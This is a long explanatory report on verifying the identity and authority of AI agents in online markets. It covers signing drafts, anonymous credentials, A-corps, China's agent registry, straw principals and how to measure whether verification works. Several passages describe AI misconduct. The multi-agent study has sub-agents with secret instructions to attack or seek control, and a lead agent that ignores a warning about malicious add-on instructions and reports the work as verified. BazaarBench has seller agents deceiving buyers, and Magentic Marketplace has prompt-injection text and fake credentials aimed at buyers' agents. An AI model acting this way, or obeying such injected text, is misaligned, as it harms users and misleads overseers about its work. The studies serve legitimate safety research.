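Signing takes few resources, but it can fail in several ways. A basic signature covers the name of the site and an expiry time, which the draft recommends setting no more than 24 hours ahead. Until the signature expires, anyone who copies it can reuse it for other requests to the same site. The draft makes signing the contents of a message optional, but an agent placing an order should do so. If someone steals a key, the company can only remove it and wait for sites to refresh their copies.

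A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), lets agents publish their purpose and expected request rate. Agents make these claims about themselves, so a site should treat them as unverified.

### Proving that an agent belongs to a group

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a way to limit each agent without identifying it. Their draft is at an early stage and has had little security analysis. It works as follows:

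1. The agent's operator registers with an organisation called an anchor. The anchor applies its own test, such as checking that the operator is a registered company or charging $100, and issues an endorsement.
2. At a new site, the agent proves that it holds an endorsement from this anchor without revealing which one. The technique is called a zero-knowledge proof.
3. The proof contains a code that stays the same whenever the agent uses that endorsement at that site during a set period. The site can therefore refuse a second attempt, but other sites see different codes.
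4. The site issues its own credential, which allows a limited number of requests.

The site can limit an agent to, say, 1,000 requests a day, but it can't ban that agent, link its visits or build up its reputation. Nor can it report the agent to the anchor, because neither can tell whose request it was. Limits per agent also fail if registering many agents is easy, since an operator with 50 endorsements can make 50 times as many requests.

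A personhood credential solves that last problem by proving that one distinct human stands behind an agent. Rescorla and Barnes's system could provide this if the anchor checked people and gave each only one endorsement. A market could then ask for the code when an account opens and keep it fixed instead of letting it change each period. A second account from the same person would produce the same code, so a ban would also cover any new accounts that person opened. This is close to the single irreplaceable pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick proposed.

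Someone still has to check every person and make sure nobody exchanges an endorsement for a new one. A buyer who loses money also has nobody to sue, because the credential shows only that the seller is a distinct person. It doesn't show that this person is supervising the agent, or even still controls it.

### Tying permission to a payment

An agent that pays by card can rely on the bank's check of the cardholder. According to *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), early payment schemes show how a signed instruction, a restricted means of payment and a proper record might fit together. The person first decides what the agent may buy, how much it may spend and when the permission expires. The seller then checks who runs the agent and whether the permission covers the purchase, applies its own limits and issues a receipt.

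A bank-card scheme such as Mastercard's can identify someone responsible for a purchase, but it can't show whether two buyers are different people, because one person can hold several cards. It also reveals more about buyers than about sellers. For example, the agent that wanted a contract translated would learn nothing about account D's owner by paying with its own principal's card.

Card payments exclude people without bank accounts, and a fixed fee of even a few cents would be too much in a market where the typical purchase costs one cent. Criminals can also use stolen cards. If someone hijacks the agent, the spending limit caps the loss but doesn't prevent it. Loosemore is unsure whether the same approach would work for services such as health and housing, where a mistake is harder to measure in money.

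### Registering a company for the agents

Arbel and colleagues want the law to recognise "A-corps", companies that humans own and AI agents run. An A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued. It would work like this:

1. The owners register the company and disclose their names. A later sale takes effect only once it is on the public record.
2. They give a master key to a managing agent.
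3. The manager gives other agents limited permissions, such as viewing network settings or spending up to $100.
4. Anyone dealing with one of these agents checks its permission. The signatures lead back through the manager to the company and its owners.

Any action taken with a valid permission would count as the A-corp's own. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside their job, but an A-corp could not argue this about a sub-agent. The A-corp would keep its number when its models changed. Public ownership records would also reveal whether A, B and C belonged to D's owner, unless the owner had registered them under other people's names.

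The owners would normally risk only what they had put into the company. If an A-corp with $500 botched a $20,000 job, the client could usually recover only the $500. Courts could hold the owners personally liable in some cases, such as fraud or a company set up with too little money. Arbel and colleagues accept limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They also argue that punishing owners for harm they couldn't practically prevent wouldn't deter anyone. A market could require a minimum amount of capital, which would work much like a deposit.

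Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to make agents themselves easier to deter. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so they think a manager will share control only with agents that have the same goals. A fine on the company would then reduce the whole group's resources. Future agents may behave this way, but those in the *Agents of Chaos* tests gave strangers authority that belonged to their owners. The proposal also needs new law, and a hobbyist would have to spend time and money on registration and give up some privacy.

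### Dividing the record between two agencies

China has built a national system that links agents to verified people or companies but doesn't reveal those identities to the businesses the agents deal with. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. The paper's lead author runs a company with a stake in the joint venture that operates the system, and the other authors work for institutions connected with it. The paper predates the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, so it contains no evidence about how well the system works in use.

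An individual registers an agent as follows:

1. The person opens an app from the State Information Center (SIC), a government body, which sends them to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security.
2. The ministry checks their face and legal identity. It gives SIC a reference number for the person but not their name.
3. The person installs SIC's connector on their own computer and registers the agent's public key. SIC issues a credential linking that key to the person's record.
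4. When a service requires proof, the agent shows that it is linked to a verified person. The service keeps a record of the proof but learns nothing about who the person is.

To trace an agent, a legal authority orders SIC to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to match that number to a name. SIC holds the records of agents and the ministry holds the names, so a thief who broke into only one of them could not link an agent to a name.

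The system can establish who answers for an agent, but a market can't see whether two agents have the same owner. The market also can't ban an owner, because the owner can register another agent. He and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens reputation. SIC can block all of one person's agents, but its procedures allow this only when an authorised government agency formally requests it. Sub-agents can also share their parent's key, so the records may not show which of them acted.

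### Straw principals and rented accounts

A straw principal is a real person whose identity someone else uses. The person may have lent it for money or under threat, or a criminal may have stolen it. A rented account is similar, but its owner passes the identity check and then hands over the login or key. He et al. expect a black market in verified identities, because every real-name system has produced one. Tracing an agent that used such an identity would lead to a real person who didn't control the agent and may have no money to compensate anyone.

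Hiring straws to pass the identity check costs less per agent when each person is checked only once. In the Chinese system, someone who has passed the face scan can register any number of agents without another scan. Suppose a straw charges $50. A buyer who wants 1,000 agents can register them all under one straw, at 5 cents each. If each person could register only five agents, the buyer would need 200 straws and $10,000. With a limit of one agent per person, the price would be $50,000. Recruiting more people also increases the risk that one of them reveals the scheme.

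Limiting how many accounts each person can open also affects whether whitewashing is profitable. In the earlier calculation, the translator stopped profiting from cheating when the cost of starting again rose from 20 to 28. If those amounts are in dollars, a straw who is paid $50 and supplies ten new accounts adds only $5 to each restart, so cheating is still profitable. With a limit of one account per person, each restart costs an extra $50, which makes cheating unprofitable.

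A limit on agents per owner works only if someone can count each owner's agents. A market using the Chinese system can't do this, because the proofs don't show which agents share an owner. A personhood credential that gives each person one fixed code per site would let the market count without learning names. The limit should also apply to accounts, since a cap on registered agents might miss sub-agents that share a key.

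A strict limit on the number of agents per owner would shut out honest companies, which may need hundreds. It is usually better to limit each owner's total influence. For example, a market could let an owner run many agents but have them share one vote on each seller and one newcomer's allowance. Checking a person's face again before a large transaction could catch some rented accounts, but someone paid to front for the account can take the second scan too.

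### The case against heavier checks

Flanagan argues that services should first ask why they need to identify an agent. A seller can check that an agent is allowed to spend $200 without knowing who gave it permission. Knowing which software sent a request does little to help a service decide whether to allow it. An agent's instructions include its user's aims and limits, which is why the flight search described earlier could reveal so much.

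Withholding names doesn't fully protect users. In the Chinese system each agent has one public identifier, so services can pool what they know about it. An agent that books appointments for one household will probably reveal whose agent it is. SIC can also link all of a person's agents into one profile, and needs only the ministry's half of the record to identify that person by name.

Heavier checks also exclude people. Face recognition works less well for some demographic groups, and He and colleagues acknowledge that people who fail the scan can't register an agent. Even a light requirement could burden a small archive or research project that collects public web pages. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026) defends automated access as a central benefit of an open internet because it helps people find, preserve and study information. Rescorla and Barnes designed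 their system partly to make it hard for sites to discriminate against individual bots.

He and colleagues reply that if nobody could ever trace an agent, its owner would have immunity. They compare agents to bank accounts, which governments no longer allow people to hold anonymously. They also argue that businesses may threaten a user's privacy more than the state does, and that dividing the record keeps names away from businesses. These are reasonable arguments for pseudonyms that can be traced to their owners only through due process, and a divided record is clearly safer than one database holding both names and agents.

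The protection this division offers depends on the courts, so it should give little reassurance to someone who mainly fears the state. Both agencies belong to the same state, and no technical barrier stops an authority from ordering both to disclose what they hold. Neither agency tells people when they are traced, and no oversight body can currently combine the two sets of logs to check for abuse. According to He and colleagues, such a system should not operate where courts can't restrain the authorities, but they decline to judge whether China meets that condition.

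A cryptographic threshold scheme could provide a stronger barrier against abuse. Several parties would hold parts of a key, and nobody could open a pseudonym until enough of them cooperated. He and colleagues concede this advantage but say the scheme would mean rebuilding the national identity service. The government would probably still appoint the parties. A third approach, used in the EU's digital identity wallet, lets users decide what to reveal. This protects them from routine exposure, but a dishonest user can choose to reveal nothing.

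Due process also burdens victims. A buyer can't find out who cheated them without starting a legal process, which few people will do over a $50 translation. A market that relies on tracing for small losses will therefore leave most of them uncompensated.

### Where the rules stood at the end of 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, was still working on drafts. Its Web Bot Auth working group published the version described above in September 2026. That draft is intended to become a standard, but it expires in March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. Rescorla and Barnes's proposal is an individual submission that no working group has adopted.

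Another IETF group maintains OAuth, the system that lets one application use a person's account on another without their password. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the group spent part of the autumn reconsidering whether OAuth's assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement. The proposals under discussion are not yet standards.

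IETF participants agree more readily that agents need standards than on what the standards should cover. Forkast reports that at one meeting in 2026, they voted 154 to 51 to set up a group on agent protocols, then rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session on tracing who had authorised an agent's actions, which was turned down in July. A session went ahead in November, but the IETF agenda limited it to use cases, scope and a possible charter, and ruled out presentations of solutions.

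The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation in February 2026 and asked for comments. The paper places no duty on market operators. In a government-funded Australian study, Reid and colleagues listed identity standards among the missing infrastructure needed to use agents safely.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this duty from August 2026. This disclosure could help a person who receives a message from an agent, but the duty doesn't require the agent to name its principal. It therefore does little for a market where everyone already knows that the sellers are agents.

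Under Chinese rules that took effect in July 2025, platforms that use the ministry's identity service to check someone may not also demand that person's real identity. He et al. say that no law requires owners to register agents in the new system. The pressure to register will depend on how many services demand proof.

### Matching the requirement to the risk

These schemes work only for agents that declare themselves. Loosemore points out that an agent may use its owner's browser or phone, so its requests appear to come from an ordinary logged-in customer. The login shows that someone controls the account, but not that a human made the request. A site must therefore also limit what any account can do, whether a human or an agent is using it.

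An operator can start with the harm a bad account could cause and whether anyone could undo it. The following requirements are a reasonable starting point:

| Activity | What to require | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes posting | A lasting key or signed requests, with limits on new accounts. If votes matter, one vote per person through a personhood credential. No legal names. | Moderators can remove a bad post, and names would put some users at risk. A lasting key lets members recognise one another but doesn't stop one person from voting many times. |
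| Paid services | A lasting account, a cap on job size and a deposit or refundable payment. For larger jobs, a bank or other intermediary should know the seller's principal. | Buyers need a record to judge and money they can recover. Tracing costs too much for small losses. An intermediary can keep the name private unless there is a serious dispute. |
| Irreversible transactions, such as sending cryptocurrency or deleting records | A verified principal with enough assets to cover a loss, permission for the exact action, a spending limit, and confirmation by the person on a separate device. Where possible, a delay before the action takes effect. | Tracing can't reverse the action and may lead to a straw with no money. Confirmation and limits also work on undeclared agents. A separate device makes it harder for the agent to approve its own request. |

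## Checking whether verification improved outcomes

There is little direct evidence on whether requirements like these work. No published experiment appears to have verified the identities of some agents in a working market but not others, then measured the fraud that followed. Operators who introduce identity checks will therefore have to measure the effect themselves, and they can easily overestimate it.

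### What to measure

Suppose a market has 900 honest sellers and 100 cheats, and verification is optional. Two thirds of the honest sellers sign up, but only 10 of the cheats do. All 100 cheats are still in the market and behave as they did before, but verification looks very effective because cheats make up 1.6% of verified sellers and 23% of the rest. Buyers who choose verified sellers are better off, while those who deal with unverified sellers face worse odds than before.

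If verification is compulsory, some cheats will move to another market, which reduces fraud in the first but may increase it in the second. Others will rent an account from someone who can pass the check, or switch to a fraud that is harder to spot, such as overcharging. Platforms also tend to introduce identity checks together with deposits, stricter moderation or limits on new accounts, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't show which of them worked. The way the data are collected may also change, as it did when coordinated comments on Moltbook collapsed.

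An operator should track at least four outcomes:

| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Place test orders for which the operator already knows the right result | Complaints may rise because buyers finally have someone to complain about |
| Buyers' losses | Count money lost per buyer, after refunds and including verification fees | The number of frauds may fall while the average loss grows |
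| Entry of honest newcomers | Record how many applicants give up during the check, and how long good new sellers wait for a first sale | The number of new accounts includes cheats who have returned |
| Misplaced trust | Have verified test accounts make true and false claims, and compare how often buyers act on each | Buyers may act on more true claims only because they believe everything |

Completed sales are a poor measure of whether outcomes improved. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents and kept a hidden record of what each seller owned and its condition. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals ended with both sides confirming completion even though the item was unavailable or worse than described. When the researchers told those sellers to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%. Average weekly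 earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly from items the sellers never had. Anyone who looked only at sales and revenue would have thought the market was improving. The experiment varied sellers' instructions rather than their identities, but an operator testing identity checks could use the same kind of hidden record.

Random assignment would deal with most of the confounds. Assigning whole categories of work is better than assigning individual sellers, because a cheat can otherwise move from the verified half of a category to the unverified half. For example, an operator with 80 categories could randomly assign 20 to identity checks, 20 to deposits, 20 to both and 20 to neither. This would show what identity checks add with and without deposits. The operator should also, as far as possible, follow sellers who leave, and run the trial long enough for a trade in rented accounts to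 develop.

### When a lasting identity should help

A trial is more informative if the operator predicts in advance where verification should work best. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) contains such predictions, based on a mathematical model with no data. The model treats exploitation as overpricing, where a seller's agent uses what it knows about a buyer to charge more than the buyer's agent considers acceptable.

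In the model, an offer above the buyer's limit damages the relationship even if the buyer rejects it, because the buyer learns what the seller is willing to try. This damage reduces later sales only if the buyer can link the offer to an identity the seller keeps using.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, a seller meets the same buyer twice. The job is worth $100 to the buyer, who considers any price above $40 exploitative. At the first meeting, the buyer accepts a price of p dollars with probability (100 − p)/100. Charging $50 therefore brings in $25 on average, while charging $40 brings in $24, so overcharging gains the seller $1.

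The second meeting is the last, so the seller charges $50 whatever happened before. If the buyer remembers being overcharged and is 9% less likely to accept, the seller expects $22.75 instead of $25. Discounted by 10% because it comes later, that $2.25 loss is worth about $2.03 at the first meeting. The loss is larger than the $1 gain from overcharging, so the seller does better to charge $40 at first.

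This result holds only if the buyer is likely enough to link the two offers to the same seller and a new identity costs the seller enough. If the chance of linking them is only 40%, the expected loss falls to 81 cents and charging $50 earns more than charging $40. If the seller can get a new identity for 50 cents, it will pay that to avoid the larger loss, and overcharging is again more profitable. Xie states the general rule that the penalty can't exceed the lower of the cost of resetting the identity and the value of the lost reputation.

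Xie therefore predicts that lasting, authenticated identities will reduce exploitation when future business matters to the seller. Ratings should also have more influence when tied to verifiable transactions. Proof that a seller followed its stated pricing rule should matter most when the seller knows much more than the buyer. Verification should spread first among parties who trade often and for large amounts.

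The model also shows limits to what verification can achieve. Suppose both sides follow the same fairness rule, which leaves the buyer 20% of the job's value. If the seller thinks the job is worth $120 and the buyer thinks it is worth $100, the seller will ask for $96 and the buyer will pay at most $80. They won't trade even if each can prove that it followed the rule. Some proofs can even make buyers worse off, because a seller who proves that its data suggest a high value may persuade the buyer to accept a higher price.

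Xie proposes testing the theory in a market where people set policies and software carries them out. The experiment would randomly vary whether identities last or can be reset, and whether sellers are rewarded over a short or long period. The theory predicts that lasting identities will help more when the period is long. If they helped just as much when sellers had no future business to lose, fear of losing it couldn't explain the improvement. An operator who saw this result should suspect that cheats had left, or that the agents' models behave differently when told that others can identify them.

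Because the software would follow fixed policies, the experiment would test the incentives of the people behind the agents. It would provide little evidence of how a language model tends to behave when it has more freedom.

### Identity checks without the rest of the package

A simulation in *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (Mano, Sugiyama and Hayashi, 2026) comes closer to the trial an operator would want, because it switches identity checks on and off separately from other protections. It models a data market with 200 buyers and 100 sellers, and 30% of the sellers always cheat. The agents are simple programs rather than language models.

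A good dataset is worth 1 to a buyer and costs 0.4, while a fraudulent one does damage worth 2 on top of its price. Buyers notice only 30% of the fraud. An excluded cheat has a 20% chance of returning under a new name unless the market checks identities. The other two protections are sharing a record of known cheats among all buyers and inspecting the data before each sale.

| Protections | Buyer's average payoff per round | Fraudulent share of purchases |
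|---|---|---|
| None | −0.21 | 29.7% |
| Shared records and inspection | 0.48 | 1.0% |
| Shared records and identity checks | 0.51 | 1.4% |
| All three | 0.54 | 0.1% |

Introducing all three protections together raises buyers' payoff by 0.75, but adding identity checks to the other two raises it by only 0.06. An operator who launched all three at once and credited the gain to identity checks would greatly overstate their effect.

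The benefit of identity checks grows as it gets easier for cheats to return. The checks add nothing to the other protections if cheats can never return, but are worth about 0.24 if cheats always return, since buyers without them then get only 0.30. The model's payoffs imply that nearly two thirds of the loss in that second case comes from sales blocked by inspection, because the buyer pays for the inspection and buys nothing. Counting only successful frauds would miss this loss.

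Identity checks also work only if buyers can find out which sellers cheat. In the market without shared records or inspection, each buyer knew only about the sellers it had caught itself, and buyers lost money on average even when cheats could not return at all. Even so, 74% of buyers kept taking part because they failed to notice most of the fraud, so high participation is weak evidence that a market is safe.

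Mano and colleagues also simulated voluntary certification, which combined an identity check with inspection. Honest sellers earned 0.40 per round without the scheme. With it, certified honest sellers earned 0.99 and uncertified ones, mostly newcomers, earned 0.03. Once the scheme was established, a higher fee could leave certified sellers slightly worse off than they had been without the scheme, but they stayed because nobody would buy from them otherwise. An operator who reported only the average profit of honest sellers, which rose to 0.69, would miss how little the uncertified ones earned.

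The simulation assumes that the identity check never fails and that cheats never change their methods, the two assumptions a real trial most needs to test. One of the researchers works for the Data Society Alliance, the Japanese body that promotes the scheme. The results are useful for working out how the protections depend on one another, but the percentages don't predict what would happen in a real market.

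### When a proven identity misleads other agents

Verification can also change how other agents treat an account, which may do harm if they mistake proof of identity for proof of competence or good intentions. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this inside teams of agents. In each of its 1,890 tasks, a lead agent had to get work done through four sub-agents. One had secret instructions to ignore a danger, carry out an attack or seek more control, while the other three served the user.

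In most tasks, the lead agent saw a label for each sub-agent. The label showed which model the sub-agent used, whether that model was a top or a cheaper one, or whether it came from the lead agent's own model family. Some labels were false. The researchers tested eight lead models in three harnesses (the software that runs an agent and connects it to its tools), though not in every combination, and collected 27,826 valid runs.

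In one run with truthful labels, a user asked for documentation of an installed add-on that contained hidden malicious instructions. The lead agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, allowed a sub-agent labelled GPT-5.6 Sol, from its own family, to edit files. A sub-agent from another family could only review the work. The reviewer warned that the malicious instructions were still active, but the lead agent kept the first sub-agent in charge, left the instructions in place and reported the work as verified.

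Even when another sub-agent contradicted the risky advice, the lead agent acted on it 72% of the time, averaged across the 16 systems tested. The lead agent got a reply from the risky sub-agent in 25.9% of tasks with the original family labels and in 74.6% with the labels reversed. The labels may not explain the whole increase, because the mix of models behind them also changed in the paper's side-by-side examples.

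The team then tried three defences. The first hid the sub-agents' identities. The second attested those identities by confirming that each sub-agent ran on the stated model. The third required a check before each action that would change anything.

A language model scored the results on eight measures from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. Two measured whether the sub-agents' replies failed at the task and whether they gave unsafe advice. Four covered errors in the lead agent's decisions, such as giving authority without evidence, missing a danger, checking too late and refusing to change course. The last two measured the harm and the loss of usefulness at the end. Eight measures in three harnesses gave 24 comparisons for each defence.

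Hiding identities improved 20 of the 24. Attesting them improved 11, worsened 12 and left one unchanged. Attestation also raised final harm in all three harnesses:

| Harness | No defence | Identities hidden | Identities attested | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Mao and colleagues explain that attestation keeps the label visible and makes it more credible. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. They tested the defences with only one lead model, MiniMax-M3, and the table gives no margins of error. In OpenClaw, attestation raised final harm by only 0.2 points. Hiding identities, the defence they favour, also raised final harm in two of the three harnesses, though by less than attestation did.

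The attestation confirmed which model a sub-agent ran on but did not reveal its secret instructions, which were the source of the danger. The sub-agents had no customers, deposit or reputation to lose, so being identified could not deter them. The experiment therefore tests whether verification creates misplaced trust, but it gave verification almost no chance to help. By contrast, linking a seller to a company that can be sued might reduce fraud even if some buyers trusted the link too much.

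### What checking before acting achieved

The checking rule blocked every action that would change something until the sub-agent had completed a fresh read-only check, such as reading the relevant file. This improved six of the eight measures in OpenCode and six in Pi, but only two in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's poor result to missing evidence, because its lead agents saw a safer reply in only 20% of tasks. The checks also increased the average task time in OpenCode from 153 seconds to 341.

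Final harm barely changed, falling by 0.3 points in OpenCode and rising by about 1 point in the other two. One possible reason is that the rule required a check but did not require anyone independent to judge the result. A malicious sub-agent could satisfy the rule by reading a file itself and then go ahead.

Data from the main experiment suggest that the timing and source of a check matter. The researchers looked at runs in OpenCode in which the lead agent heard from all four sub-agents and received evidence against one of them. The risk carried through to the end in 13.4% of tasks when the lead agent corrected its decision before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it did so afterwards. The risky advice remained in favour 24% of the time when the evidence came from a sub-agent in the lead agent's own model family, compared with 3.3% when it came from another family. The researchers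 did not randomly assign the timing or source of corrections, so easier tasks may explain part of these gaps.

This is a reason for a market to have a different model check the work before the buyer pays. Erlei and Meub found something similar in their repair market, where fixed seller labels helped more consistently when buyers could verify which treatment they had received.

### Whether agents can tell good credentials from bad

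If buyers' agents act on more claims from verified accounts, that is an improvement only if they get better at separating true claims from false ones. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) tested this by giving models the same claim in pairs of situations, one where it was true and one where it was false, and the models could not see which was which.

Some claims came with authenticated delegation, meaning proof of the sender's identity and authority to act for someone else. With this proof, Claude acted on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, did so 33 to 38 points more often. Both models' rates of acting on true claims rose by similar amounts. The proof made the models more willing to act, but it didn't help them tell true claims from false ones.

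The models' behaviour may be reasonable, since proof of authority can be a good reason to follow an instruction, but it is dangerous when an authorised sender is wrong. The experiment also combined identity with authority, so it can't show the effect of proving identity alone.

A further test varied the evidence about a message's source, and the three models responded differently. Claude acted on none of the false claims and Llama acted on 98.3% of them, with or without a signature. Adding a signature reduced the share of false claims Nemotron acted on from half to none, but Nemotron also acted on far fewer true ones. An operator can't assume that a verified badge will affect every buyer's agent in the same way.

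Buyers' agents also face sellers who invent credentials. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft's simulated market, customers' agents ordered from restaurants or hired contractors. In one condition, a restaurant's description included fake honours such as a Michelin listing and a James Beard award nomination. The study compared this with an honest description and with other tricks, including made-up reviews and text posing as instructions to the customer's agent.

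Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the tricks, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the fake credentials. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate. Fake credentials clearly increased the two small models' payments to dishonest businesses. All of these models are at least a year old, so the ranking is a poor guide to current agents, but the variation between models is still a reason to test the agents a market's buyers use.

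The experiment included no genuine credentials, so an agent that ignored every credential would have passed, even though it would also have ignored a real one. A useful follow-up would include both real and fake credentials and a way to tell them apart, then measure whether agents use it.

Agents in the same market also chose the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. This bias could completely hide the effect of verification. If buyers' agents take the first offer, a verified seller who replies second will gain almost nothing from its badge. A trial should therefore randomise the order in which offers arrive, or at least record it.

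### What South Korea's real-name rule can teach

South Korea made the best-known attempt to improve online behaviour by verifying people's identities. From 2007, the law required large websites to verify users before letting them post. Users could still post under a nickname, so they could be traced even if readers didn't see their names.

The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012. It found no clear evidence that illegal posts had fallen significantly and noted that users had moved to foreign websites that did not have to follow the rule. The judges concluded that the public benefit was too uncertain to justify the restriction on free speech.

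Agents would probably move to foreign sites too, and may do so faster, because an owner can point an agent at another market by changing a line in its instructions. A national rule could therefore push the worst sellers elsewhere while honest ones pay for compliance.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A person who knows that a comment can be traced may hold back out of fear or embarrassment. Tracing an agent's comment has to work mainly through the agent's owner, who may not read what it posts. South Korea could also check users against national registration numbers, which are limited to one per person, while one person can run thousands of agents. The rule was aimed at abusive and illegal comments, which often involve no money, so it provides little evidence about whether a seller would stop cheating if a buyer could find its owner and recover the payment.
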